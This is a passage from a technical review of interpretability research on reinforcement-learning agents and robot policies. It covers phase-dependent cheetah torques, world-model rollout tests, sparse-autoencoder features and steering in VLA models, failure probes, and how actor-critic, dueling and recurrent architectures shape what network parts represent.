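For each phase, Yasui and colleagues then fitted a simple model in which each torque is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. The models explained 61% to 90% of the variation in torque, with the lowest figure as the front leg lands and the highest at take-off. Different inputs contributed most in different phases.

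| Phase | What the cheetah does | Leading inputs | Where they act most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flies with its legs spread | Torso height, vertical velocity, thigh angles | Several joints |
| 1 | Lands on the front leg | Torso height, front thigh angle | Front foot |
| 2 | Pulls in the rear leg | Pitch rate, rear thigh velocity | Front foot |
| 3 | Pulls in the rear leg | Rear thigh velocity, torso height | Front leg |
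| 4 | Leans back | Pitch rate | Front shin |
| 5 | Takes off | Pitch angle, front thigh angle | Rear shin, front foot |
| 6–7 | Flies leaning back, lands on the rear leg or both | Torso height | Front shin |
| 8 | Jumps again | Rear thigh motion | Rear foot |
| 9 | Rises | Torso height | Front foot |

A label that gives a feature one fixed meaning can therefore miss changes in what the feature does. Suppose a unit in the cheetah's network tracked pitch rate throughout the stride. The label "pitch rate" would be accurate at every step, but the unit might adjust the front foot in phase 2, adjust the front shin in phase 4 and do little in phase 9. Averaging over a whole run would also hide much of its effect. Phase 4 accounts for 615 of the 5,000 steps, so a feature that matters only in that phase would show about 12% of its phase 4 effect in the average. A lander may have the same problem,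 since it flies differently at different heights, but a running body cycles through its phases several times a second.

The table may overstate how much the policy itself changes, because an input's contribution depends on how much that input varies within a phase. Suppose a torque always equals $2x + y$. In a phase where $x$ varies by 0.1 and $y$ by 1, $y$ appears to dominate. If the ranges are swapped in the next phase, $x$ appears to dominate, although the rule is the same. The same problem affects Yasui and colleagues' conclusion that the policy switches course at phase 5 according to pitch rate. They based it on finding that pitch rate contributed more in the states that led to phase 6, but pitch rate may vary more in those states. One could test their conclusion by restarting the simulator in phase 5, changing only the pitch rate the network receives, and recording which phase follows.

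Yasui and colleagues analysed only states and actions, not the hidden layers. They attribute the phases to the policy in their title and conclusions, but their evidence is about the motion. A hand-written controller that runs steadily would also produce repeating phases. The study shows that a method for describing behaviour works on one continuous-control agent, but not which features the network contains.

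### World models on 30 control tasks

Some agents contain a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. An encoder turns the observation into a vector $z$, and the model predicts the next $z$ from the present one and the action. If an agent does well, it is tempting to assume that its world model has learned the physics of the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this assumption. They gave the model a starting observation and a recorded list of actions, let it predict $H$ steps ahead without seeing anything further, and compared its prediction $\hat{z}_H$ with the encoding $z_H$ of what had really happened:

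$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat{z}_H)$$

They call this latent rollout consistency (LRC). A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon.

They began with three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained three kinds of world model on each task, with four seeds, from either the exact physical state or camera images. On the cart task, a model called TD-MPC2 had a ten-step LRC of 97% with the state and only 30% with images, although the agent solved the task in both cases.

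The agent could do this because TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and learns to predict reward and value, so it needs to plan only three steps ahead. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts and planned with the predicted physics alone, agents that received the state still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on both swing-up tasks, but agents that received images scored only about 550 with the pendulum and 400 with the cart. LeWM, a model trained on images of the cart, showed the opposite mismatch, with a ten-step LRC of 97% but a reward of only 151, against 757 for the version that received the state.

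Probes would not have revealed the poor predictions. In a separate test, the researchers planned with the true simulator and added noise to its transitions. LRC and reward fell, but a decoder could still read the state perfectly at every noise level. A network can therefore represent a body's position and speed accurately and still mispredict where the body will go next.

They then ran the prediction test on a much larger TD-MPC2 model, with 317 million parameters, which other researchers had trained on 30 tasks with 11 kinds of body. The main finding held up, with reward and 30-step LRC uncorrelated across tasks ($\rho = -0.11$). In most of the walking tasks, the model earned almost the maximum reward with an LRC near zero. With only 30 tasks, the 95% range for the correlation runs from about $-0.45$ to $0.26$, so a moderate relationship is possible. But the walking tasks are clear counterexamples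 to the idea that success requires accurate long-range prediction.

In the small tasks, models that received the physical state usually predicted well. The large model also receives the state, but its predictions for walking and hopping bodies went wrong within a few steps. LRC fell as the number of state variables rose ($\rho = -0.53$). Some of this may be due to the physics, since a small error about when a foot touches the ground can grow quickly in any model. The researchers trained a plain network on the true states as a benchmark for the three simple tasks, and doing the same for the walker would show how much of the error is avoidable.

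The study shows that a test of internal predictions works on continuous control, and that one warning drawn from simple tasks also applies to harder ones. It did not track any single feature across tasks.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on a robot policy

VLAs, the robot policies that follow written instructions, differ from a lander agent in much more than their output. They have billions of parameters, start from a network pretrained on images and text, and learn to move mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by learning from reward.

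They also don't all produce continuous actions in the same sense. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, writes each action as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which software then converts into motor commands. This makes it similar to the actors that choose among bins. $\pi_{0.5}$, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second network, called an action expert, which refines random numbers into a sequence of real-valued commands in ten steps. Evidence from $\pi_{0.5}$ is therefore more relevant to continuous outputs than evidence from OpenVLA.

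Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on both. The lander's network computes one activation vector per layer at each time step. $\pi_{0.5}$ computes nearly 800, because it splits each camera image into 256 patches and treats every patch and every word of the instruction as a separate token. Swann and colleagues averaged these vectors into one per time step. In the backbone, the part that processes images and text, the averaged vector has 2,048 numbers. Their SAE reconstructs it from at most 100 of 2,048 features. They made the dictionary the same size as the layer because larger ones had far more dead features and were no easier to interpret.

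On the study's project page, Swann and colleagues describe the time step as the natural unit for robot data. A time step pairs one observation with one decision about how to move, while a single image patch means little by itself. Averaging the tokens within each time step also saves storage. Storing every token from one layer for 2,000 recorded episodes would take about 3.5 terabytes, while the averages take less than 5 gigabytes.

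However, averaging may cause the SAE to miss a feature of a small object, because a pattern that adds 10 to the activation of a single patch adds only about 0.013 to the average over 800 tokens. The average also doesn't show whether a feature came from the image, the instruction or a particular camera. Swann and colleagues also tried SAEs on less heavily averaged data, and found these SAEs promising but generally harder to interpret.

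Of 120 randomly chosen features, 95 were labelled interpretable because their activity lined up with a recognisable event or scene. In $\pi_{0.5}$, one feature was active when the gripper grasped or released an object, twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active while the arm carried something, and grew stronger as the arm neared the goal. A version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on different data, with actions given as joint positions instead of gripper movements, had a similar but noisier grasp-and-release feature. This is good evidence that similar kinds of feature appear in different robot policies, but it does not show that the two grasp-and-release features are the same, because people matched them by their descriptions.

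The researchers also trained seven SAEs from different seeds and found much the same leading features in each. All seven used activations from the same trained policy, so the agreement shows that the SAE results are stable across seeds, but not that a newly trained policy would have the same features.

### General and memorised features

Most of the features were tied to a few recorded episodes. One might be active through most of a demonstration in a particular office, for example, and almost nowhere else. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised, and call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes. To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to four statistics. For policies trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the log-odds that a feature is general are

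$$-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell$$

Here $o$ is how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, $c$ is the share of episodes in which it is active, $a$ is its typical peak strength, and $\ell$ is how long it stays on as a share of the episode. DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots in many places, has its own fitted formula. The table sums over the examined layers of each policy's backbone.

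| Policy and data | Tasks in the data | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 10 | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | 40 | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, DROID | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |

The share of general features rises with the variety of the data, as the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun would suggest. But LIBERO and DROID use different formulas to classify features, which makes their shares harder to compare. For example, suppose a feature is active in half of all episodes, switches on an average of 1.5 times in each, and has a value of 0.1 for both strength and duration. The LIBERO formula gives it a 39% chance of being general and the DROID formula gives it 61%, so the same statistics would count as memorised in one row and general in another. OpenVLA also differs from $\pi_{0.5}$ in its architecture, so its low figure may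 not be due to its data alone.

A comparison within DROID avoids the change of formula and shows a much smaller effect. The median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps of further training and 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a policy trained with knowledge insulation, which prevents the action expert's training from changing the backbone. Swann and colleagues describe these shifts as subtle.

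The label "memorised" is also stronger than the formula justifies. One feature was active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, when the arm is in its home position, whatever the task. Because it switches on only once per episode, the formula gives it a 27% chance of being general. Even if it were active in every episode, the figure would be only 37%. In the DROID data, a lid-grasping feature responded to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes, but the formula classed it as memorised because few episodes involve lids. Swann and colleagues discuss both cases and conclude that they have probably undercounted general features.

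Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high share of memorised features results from the method. They trained their SAEs on every token separately and used larger dictionaries, with 16,384 features for a layer of OpenVLA. They also replaced human labelling with a fixed rule. Before looking at any feature, they wrote a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on episodes they had not used to choose it.

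In each set of OpenVLA tasks, the labels for 15 to 31 features representing upcoming actions and 13 to 28 representing the state of the scene still applied when the robot started from new positions. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder and chose labels on nine tasks, and some of those labels still applied on a tenth. No labels still applied for individual neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

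This is a much better test of meaning than inspecting the episodes where a feature is most active. But at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4%, passed it with new starting positions, so it does not refute the claim that most features are narrow. The features that failed may represent something missing from the list, so they aren't necessarily memorised. A name can hold even if the feature is active in only one in twenty cases of its concept, so a feature named "moving down" may cover only one kind of downward movement.

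The tenth task was held out from the SAE and the naming rule, but OpenVLA's developers had already trained these versions of the model on all ten tasks in each set. The result therefore shows that a name chosen on some of a policy's training tasks can hold on another. Whether it would hold on a task the policy had never trained on is still untested.

The SAE's advantage over simpler methods also depended on the kind of concept. Ahmed and colleagues studied the action expert of a third policy, LingBot-VLA, in a task where two arms lift a pot. With an SAE, they identified 28 or 29 concepts about upcoming movements, depending on the SAE's seed, and 9 or 10 about the state of the scene. With single activations instead, they identified 25 and 4. Many directions in an action expert correlate with the upcoming movement simply because the network is about to output it, so finding a movement feature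 there is weak evidence that the SAE has uncovered anything hidden.

### What happens when researchers steer a robot

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed single neurons instead of SAE features. In the networks they studied, each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the network's running total, and one can compute which words that vector makes more likely. The researchers chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with words for fast or slow and held them at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. On average, the arm moved 28% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, although in at least one comparison it moved slightly less.

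They also steered a real arm with $\pi_0$-FAST, an earlier relative of $\pi_{0.5}$. Steering neurons for "low" made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, and steering neurons for "slow" made the policy's commands smaller. Steering neurons for "high" and "fast" made little difference. The researchers had trained this policy on demonstrations at various heights and speeds, so steering may have selected among movements it had already learned. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands, so this test shows only how steering changed the commands the policy proposed.

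These experiments show that steering can work on robots and that two policies have usable neurons for similar ideas. Both policies choose tokens, so the experiments provide little evidence about continuous outputs. Häon and colleagues report that the meaning of a neuron's vector can shift across models, tasks and time, and that a vector associated with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another. The method can't be applied to a lander, because a lander's network has no vocabulary from which to read a neuron's meaning.

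Swann and colleagues steered $\pi_{0.5}$, whose action expert outputs real numbers. When they amplified a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the simulated arm hovered above the object without picking it up. When they amplified the feature for carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. They tried each feature on three tasks and found the same effect every time. This is evidence that a feature can have a consistent effect across tasks in a continuous-control policy, though all the tasks came from the policy's training data. Many other features with clear labels had weak or unpredictable effects.

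The effect of steering also depends on which layer a feature is in. In both versions of $\pi_{0.5}$, steering along features in the last layer of the backbone had no effect on the arm's motion, probably because the action expert reads from inside each backbone layer, so nothing uses the last layer's final output.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the effects of their named features most thoroughly. They held one feature of OpenVLA at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot attempted the tenth task, which they had not used to find or name the features. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, for example, a feature for sideways movement raised that share from 0% to 97% and shifted the arm by 20 centimetres within 20 steps. Other features and random directions of the same size raised the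 share by at most 8 percentage points. The named features therefore kept their meaning and effect on the held-out task.

The same experiment on $\pi_{0.5}$ gave the opposite result. Holding a feature named for movement along $+x$ at a high value reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. The names were accurate, since the tested features correctly predicted the arm's direction of movement at least 90% of the time. Directions found by supervised probes also pointed the wrong way, so the SAE was not the cause.

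One possible explanation lies in how the action expert refines its output. Let $x_\tau$ be its draft of the commands at stage $\tau$, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action $a$. In the standard version of this method, the network learns to output the correction

$$\frac{a - x_\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

Near the end, the draft is almost equal to the finished action, so a feature that tracks the draft will predict the action very well. But if a researcher forces that feature up, the network responds as though the draft had already gone too far in that direction, and corrects it the other way. If this is what happens, forcing up a feature that represents the intended action separately from the draft should move the action in the direction the feature is named for.

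What a feature predicts can carry over from one policy to another even when its effect on behavior does not. In OpenVLA, which selects tokens, features that predict a movement also tend to produce it. Similar features in $\pi_{0.5}$, which refines real numbers, predict the movement but oppose it, so anyone who steered $\pi_{0.5}$ based on the OpenVLA result would have moved the arm the wrong way. The form of the output may not be responsible for this difference, because the two policies also differ in size, training and architecture.

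### Reading progress and failure

Other researchers have asked whether a robot policy's activations show that an attempt is going wrong. They usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten simulated tasks and used the activations from most of them to train simple predictors of whether an attempt would fail. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with raw activations, so the SAE kept the information relevant to predicting failure without adding to it.

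A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover, so Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and let the policy retry from each to find the point after which it almost never succeeded. Before that point, SAE features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.71. An alarm with a high threshold caught 33% of failures in time and also went off in 14% of successful attempts. A lower threshold caught 88% of failures in time but gave false alarms in 64% of successful attempts.

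The held-out attempts came from the same ten tasks, some of which are much harder than others. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy and 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. On these two tasks, a predictor given only the name of the task would have an AUROC of 0.84. The figures for all ten tasks may therefore partly reflect which task the robot was doing. Comparing failures and successes within each task would remove this possibility.

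Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features associated with failure. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. On the moka pot task, the feature's activity rose when the arm stalled near a pot. The feature might represent being stuck in general, but the researchers generated and tested descriptions separately for each task, so they did not establish that one description fits all four. Across 12 feature-task pairs, the descriptions predicted activity on new clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions.

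Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, did test their method on tasks left out of its training. They trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to read how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If the average demonstration takes $\mu$ steps, the warning score at step $t$ is

$$\hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the probe's reading. Suppose demonstrations take 200 steps on average. At step 150, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe reads 0.60, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.35.

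With $\pi_{0.5}$ on six simulated tasks, this score separated failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers trained the probe on three of the tasks and tested it on the other three, over all 20 ways of dividing them. On a real arm with six other tasks, they scored individual moments instead of whole attempts. The AUROC was then 0.78 with all tasks in the probe's training data and 0.81 on tasks left out of it. As with OpenVLA's tenth task, the policy had trained on every task, including those left out of the probe's training data.

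This is good evidence that remaining progress can be read from the same direction across several tasks. The failure scores are harder to interpret because the formula includes elapsed time. A robot that stays stuck until the time limit will get a high score even if the probe's reading never changes. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this problem in their own work by comparing a monitor that used their named features with a rule that raised an alarm whenever an attempt ran unusually long. The monitor raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, while the rule took 49 to 158 steps. Their monitor of $\pi_{0.5}$ had an AUROC of 0.99 on new object layouts in simulation. On a real robot, where operators stopped failing attempts within about two seconds, its main version scored 0.60 to 0.70, which was not clearly better than chance.

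Much of the progress signal may also predate the robot training. PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which $\pi_{0.5}$ was built, was never trained to control a robot. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on it, the AUROC was 0.88, against 0.93 for $\pi_{0.5}$ in the same comparison. A camera image often shows how far a task has progressed, so a progress feature in a robot policy may come from general visual training and carry over between tasks for that reason.

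## Why the role of a network part depends on architecture and algorithm

The opposite effects of steering in OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can't be traced to any single difference between the two robot policies. Differences are easier to isolate in smaller agents, where researchers can train one network with several algorithms, or several networks with one algorithm, and compare what each part learns to do. The network's connections limit which outputs a part can affect. The training loss determines which information is useful for that part to keep, and the task determines how much of that information the network has to work out for itself.

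### Actor and critic

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* compares actors and critics that share most of their layers (a common trunk) with fully separate ones on the 16 Procgen games. It measures what a representation contains by mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

which is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent and grows as one makes the other easier to predict. The table shows how PPO's representations changed when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a common trunk.

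| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this point on | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The study explains the split with the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The smallest representation that supports perfect decisions has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The smallest that supports perfect value predictions has a state for each possible return, which depends on how many parts remain. The number of remaining parts doesn't indicate whether the current part is defective, so an actor with only the critic's representation could do no better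 than reject everything.

Knowing the level helps a critic because levels differ in how much reward they still offer. In an actor, it is a danger sign. If $L$ is the set of training levels, $Z_A$ the actor's representation and $D$ the width of the range of possible returns, the actor's average return on training levels exceeds its average on all levels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

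For returns between −5 and 5 and 200 training levels, this bound is $\sqrt{I(Z_A;L)}$, which does not include the critic's representation. An actor whose activations identify the level exactly has $I = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$, which allows a gap of up to 2.3 points.

A trunk shared by the actor and critic has to hold the information that both need. Separate networks outperformed a shared trunk with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not seem to remove the conflict between the two. Sharing a trunk also makes its features harder to interpret, because a feature may serve mainly the critic.

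However, using separate networks is not enough to produce the split. PPG (phasic policy gradient) alternates PPO with a phase in which the actor's layers also learn to predict returns, and DCPG is a close variant. The next table shows what share of the level information in the observations each representation keeps.

| Algorithm | Common trunk | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
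| PPO | 65% | 52% | 88% |
| PPG | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| DCPG | 78% | 76% | 82% |

Only PPO's actor clearly loses level information when it gets its own network. PPG's actor gains some, which the study attributes mainly to the many extra updates in PPG's auxiliary phase.

Adding a loss can make one network retain information much as the other does. An ordinary PPO actor keeps 52% of the level information and almost all of the action information, while the critic keeps 88% of the level information and 86% of the action information. When the actor was trained with an extra loss that makes distances between its representations reflect differences in value, it kept 85% and 88%, much like an ordinary critic. An extra loss for predicting the environment's dynamics moved the critic closer to the ordinary actor, at 77% and 99%. The architecture was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that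 the loss determines these roles.

The 37% rise in the actor's information about returns comes mainly from the observations, which themselves contain more of this information. Nothing in PPO trains a separate actor to predict returns, and the share of the available information it keeps hardly changes (89% with a trunk, 90% without). The critic's estimates shape the policy's updates, and the study concludes that they push the agent towards situations that are informative for the critic. A comparison of two landers' networks should therefore run both on the same recorded states, so that differences between their flights aren't mistaken for differences between the networks.

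The study reports the same specialisation in four continuous-control tasks, where the agent sees camera images with unrelated videos playing over them. This suggests that the specialisation does not depend on discrete actions. But mutual information measures only what one could read from the activations, and the study did not test whether removing any of that information changes the agent's behaviour.

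### Value and advantage streams

A DQN has no separate critic, but its wiring can still divide the work. A dueling DQN splits after its common layers into a stream that outputs one number $V(s)$ and a stream that outputs a number $A(s,a)$ for each action. With $n$ actions, it combines them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

Without subtracting the mean of $A$, the network could add 10 to $V$ and take 10 from every $A$ without changing any action value, so neither stream would have a definite meaning. The subtraction makes $V$ the average of the action values. Suppose a lander's action values are 50 for the main engine, 30 for the left engine, and 20 each for the right engine and doing nothing. Then $V$ is 30, although the expected return from the best action is 50. The "value" stream therefore does not output the value function of the agent's policy.

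The formula also fixes part of each stream's role. In any task and after any amount of training, a feature that feeds only the value stream changes all action values by the same amount. Removing such a feature from a trained lander could make its predicted values for all four actions wrong in every state without changing which action it chooses.

Experiments are needed to find out what each stream responds to. When Wang and colleagues introduced the dueling network in 2016, they applied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, to an agent playing the driving game Enduro. The value stream responded to the road ahead, and the advantage stream responded mainly to cars close in front. The maps fit the idea that the agent's choice of action matters only when a collision is near, but they come from selected frames.

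Nasir, Dossa and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer*, asked whether layers trained on CartPole are useful in LunarLander. They copied two hidden layers of 128 units, started the input and output layers afresh, and kept the copied layers frozen for the first 100 of 500 episodes. They compared a dueling DQN with a Double DQN, which has ordinary wiring but a different training target:

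$$r + \gamma\, Q^-\!\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $Q^-$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. One network picks the next action and the other evaluates it, which reduces the overestimates that arise when the same network does both. The table gives average validation rewards in LunarLander over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| | Trained from scratch | With layers from CartPole |
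|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 161 ± 51 | 183 ± 32 |
| Dueling DQN | 72 ± 115 | −157 ± 15 |

The copied layers made no significant difference to the Double DQN ($p = 0.42$), but every dueling agent that received them ended with a negative score. Elsewhere the paper reports validation rewards after transfer of about −60 for the Double DQN and −370 for the dueling agents, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the dueling agents scored much lower in both accounts.

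Nasir and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, and suggest that an advantage stream suited to CartPole's symmetrical actions is a poor match for the lander. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two agents differ in both training target (the "double" change) and architecture (the "dueling" change). Training a dueling network with the Double DQN target would separate the two effects. The dueling agents were also unstable before any transfer, and nobody examined what either stream represented. Another control, copying frozen layers with random weights, would show whether the harm came from anything the network had learned in CartPole.

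### Memory

A network controlling the standard lander needs no memory, because its eight inputs describe the craft's motion completely. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) removes the angular velocity and reduces the angle to a single bit that shows whether the craft is close to upright. The network then needs memory to infer spin from past observations and actions, instead of copying it from an input.

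All the agents in this comparison were recurrent, meaning that they pass a memory vector $s_t$ from one step to the next. They differed in how the previous action enters the update. If $x_t$ contains the new observation and the old memory, the additive and multiplicative updates in a simple recurrent network are

$$s_t = \sigma(W x_t + U a_{t-1} + b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_t = \sigma(W_{a_{t-1}} x_t)$$

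where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In the additive update, an action shifts the result by a fixed amount before $\sigma$. In the multiplicative update, each action has its own weight matrix. The difference affects what a single unit can represent. Suppose the craft has just stopped being upright, and which way it tilts depends on which side engine fired. A multiplicative unit can become positive after one engine and negative after the other while staying at zero if the craft is still upright. An additive unit can't, because the observation pushes it in the same direction whichever engine fired. The additive network would have to spread the signed tilt over several units, and a search for single tilt neurons could find one in the first network and miss it in the second.

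In the lander task, Schlegel and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a more elaborate kind of memory cell, and ran each version 20 times. The multiplicative agents learned fastest and reached about 100 points per episode. Their memory held 64 numbers, compared with 152 for the additive agents, which eventually learned similar policies.

The researchers examined the memory vectors only in a simpler task, a ring of ten positions where one looks different from the rest. For the median seed, two-dimensional maps of these vectors showed the multiplicative network grouping them by position, while the additive network failed to separate the positions. Such maps can distort distances, but the architecture seems to have affected which quantity the network represented. The advantage also depended on the task. In a corridor where the agent only had to remember a signal from the start, GRUs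 without action input did best. When the agent also had to keep track of which way it was facing, recurrent networks without action input failed to learn.

Sokoban provides a more direct comparison of networks with and without memory. In this puzzle, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move. They trained a linear probe to read, for every square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed moves against false ones, was 86%, and it predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

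Editing the activations so that the probe read a different direction moved the box in that direction in 49% of cases, or 83% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. A probe for the agent's own route had an F1 score of 72%, but edits based on it worked in only 7% of cases. Even within one network, how well a probe could read information was therefore a poor guide to whether the network used it. Bush and colleagues found similar plans at about the same time, with interventions on 200 handcrafted levels.

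The researchers also trained a feed-forward network, which has no memory, on the same puzzle. It had a plan too, and the box probe's F1 score was 84.5%, although on a different set of levels. The two networks form their plans differently. The recurrent network's plan improves over time, so a recurrent layer may hold a poor plan at the start of a level and a good one a few steps later. Giving this network six extra steps of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. It also removed about 75% of the circles that the agent often walks early in a level, apparently to gain time. The feed-forward network computes its plan afresh at each move, refining it from the early to the middle layers within a single pass. The evidence for the feed-forward network comes from probes alone, so its plan may not drive its moves in the same way.

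The available actions also affected how the recurrent agent got its thinking time. When the researchers added a "do nothing" action with a smaller penalty than moving, the agent replaced many of its circles with waiting, but the total number of steps it spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. Comparing only the agent's movements would therefore miss that waiting served the same purpose as circling.

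DreamerV3 combines memory with a world model and learns to act in imagined episodes. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes its state as a pair $(h_t, z_t)$, where $h_t$ is a deterministic memory and $z_t$ is a random variable. When the model trains on recorded experience, $z_t$ depends on the current observation. Imagined episodes have no observations, so the model predicts $z_t$ from memory. A label given to a feature in $z_t$ based on recorded experience may therefore not apply in imagined episodes, where the feature can reflect a prediction instead of an observation.

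Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched the agent for small subnetworks that store memories and act on them. Some retained full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters, and edits that used these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This suggests that even a large agent can store and use memories in a small part of its network. However, the search is a form of training, because it selects connections that make the agent succeed. Sobotka also found that keeping only the selected connections can improve a model that has not finished training, so some of the skill comes from the selection. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much.

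### World models

The evidence on world models concerns location more than role. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* compares two models that learned to predict the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND predicts the image itself by removing noise, using a network with an encoder that shrinks the image to a narrow bottleneck, a decoder that expands it again, and shortcuts between the two.

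The study trained linear probes on every layer and scored them by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse. In Breakout, probes on the two models' best layers score almost the same. They score 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND for the ball's horizontal position, where a probe on the raw pixels scores −1.31, and 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. Probes on both models score above 0.99 for the paddle and the game score, but so does a probe on the raw pixels, so those results show little about the models.

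The layers tell the models apart. The table gives the scores for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout.

| Part of the model | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| IRIS, before the transformer | 0.83 |
| IRIS, transformer layers | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| DIAMOND, early encoder | as low as −1.45 |
| DIAMOND, last encoder stage | 0.78 |
| DIAMOND, bottleneck | 0.81 |
| DIAMOND, one of the decoder stages | −0.27 |

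IRIS encodes the ball's position before the transformer, which only passes it on. The study suggests that the transformer predicts how things move, which a probe on single frames would miss. In DIAMOND, the position becomes readable to a linear probe at the bottleneck. A later decoder stage still encodes it, since a nonlinear probe there scores 0.91, but a linear probe largely misses it.

The very negative scores need some caution because a probe on a layer with many activations can easily overfit its training frames. A funnel-shaped network has the most activations at its wide ends, so some of the pattern may come from overfitting and not from how DIAMOND represents the ball. The scores also depend on the game. In Pong, the best scores are 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, and the decoder stage that scored −0.27 in Breakout scores 0.95. A claim such as "the ball's position is in the bottleneck"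 can therefore fail when the game changes, even if the architecture stays the same.

### Different learning rules on the same network

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) kept the network fixed and changed the algorithm. They trained agents on four Atari games using A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns. To see what each agent relied on, they divided its output into shares, traced these back through the network to the pixels, and added up the shares for each object. They call the result attention, but it is unrelated to the attention heads of a transformer.

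In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms first shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before their results improved. Later, DQN and QR-DQN agents gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while A2C and PPO agents gave about 20%. Three other saliency methods showed the same pattern.

Saliency maps have a poor record as evidence, so the behavioural check matters most. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changes to the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of them. The algorithms also had distinct profiles in the other three games. Separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the games, where 0 means that agents of different algorithms are indistinguishable and 1 means that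 they are completely separate.

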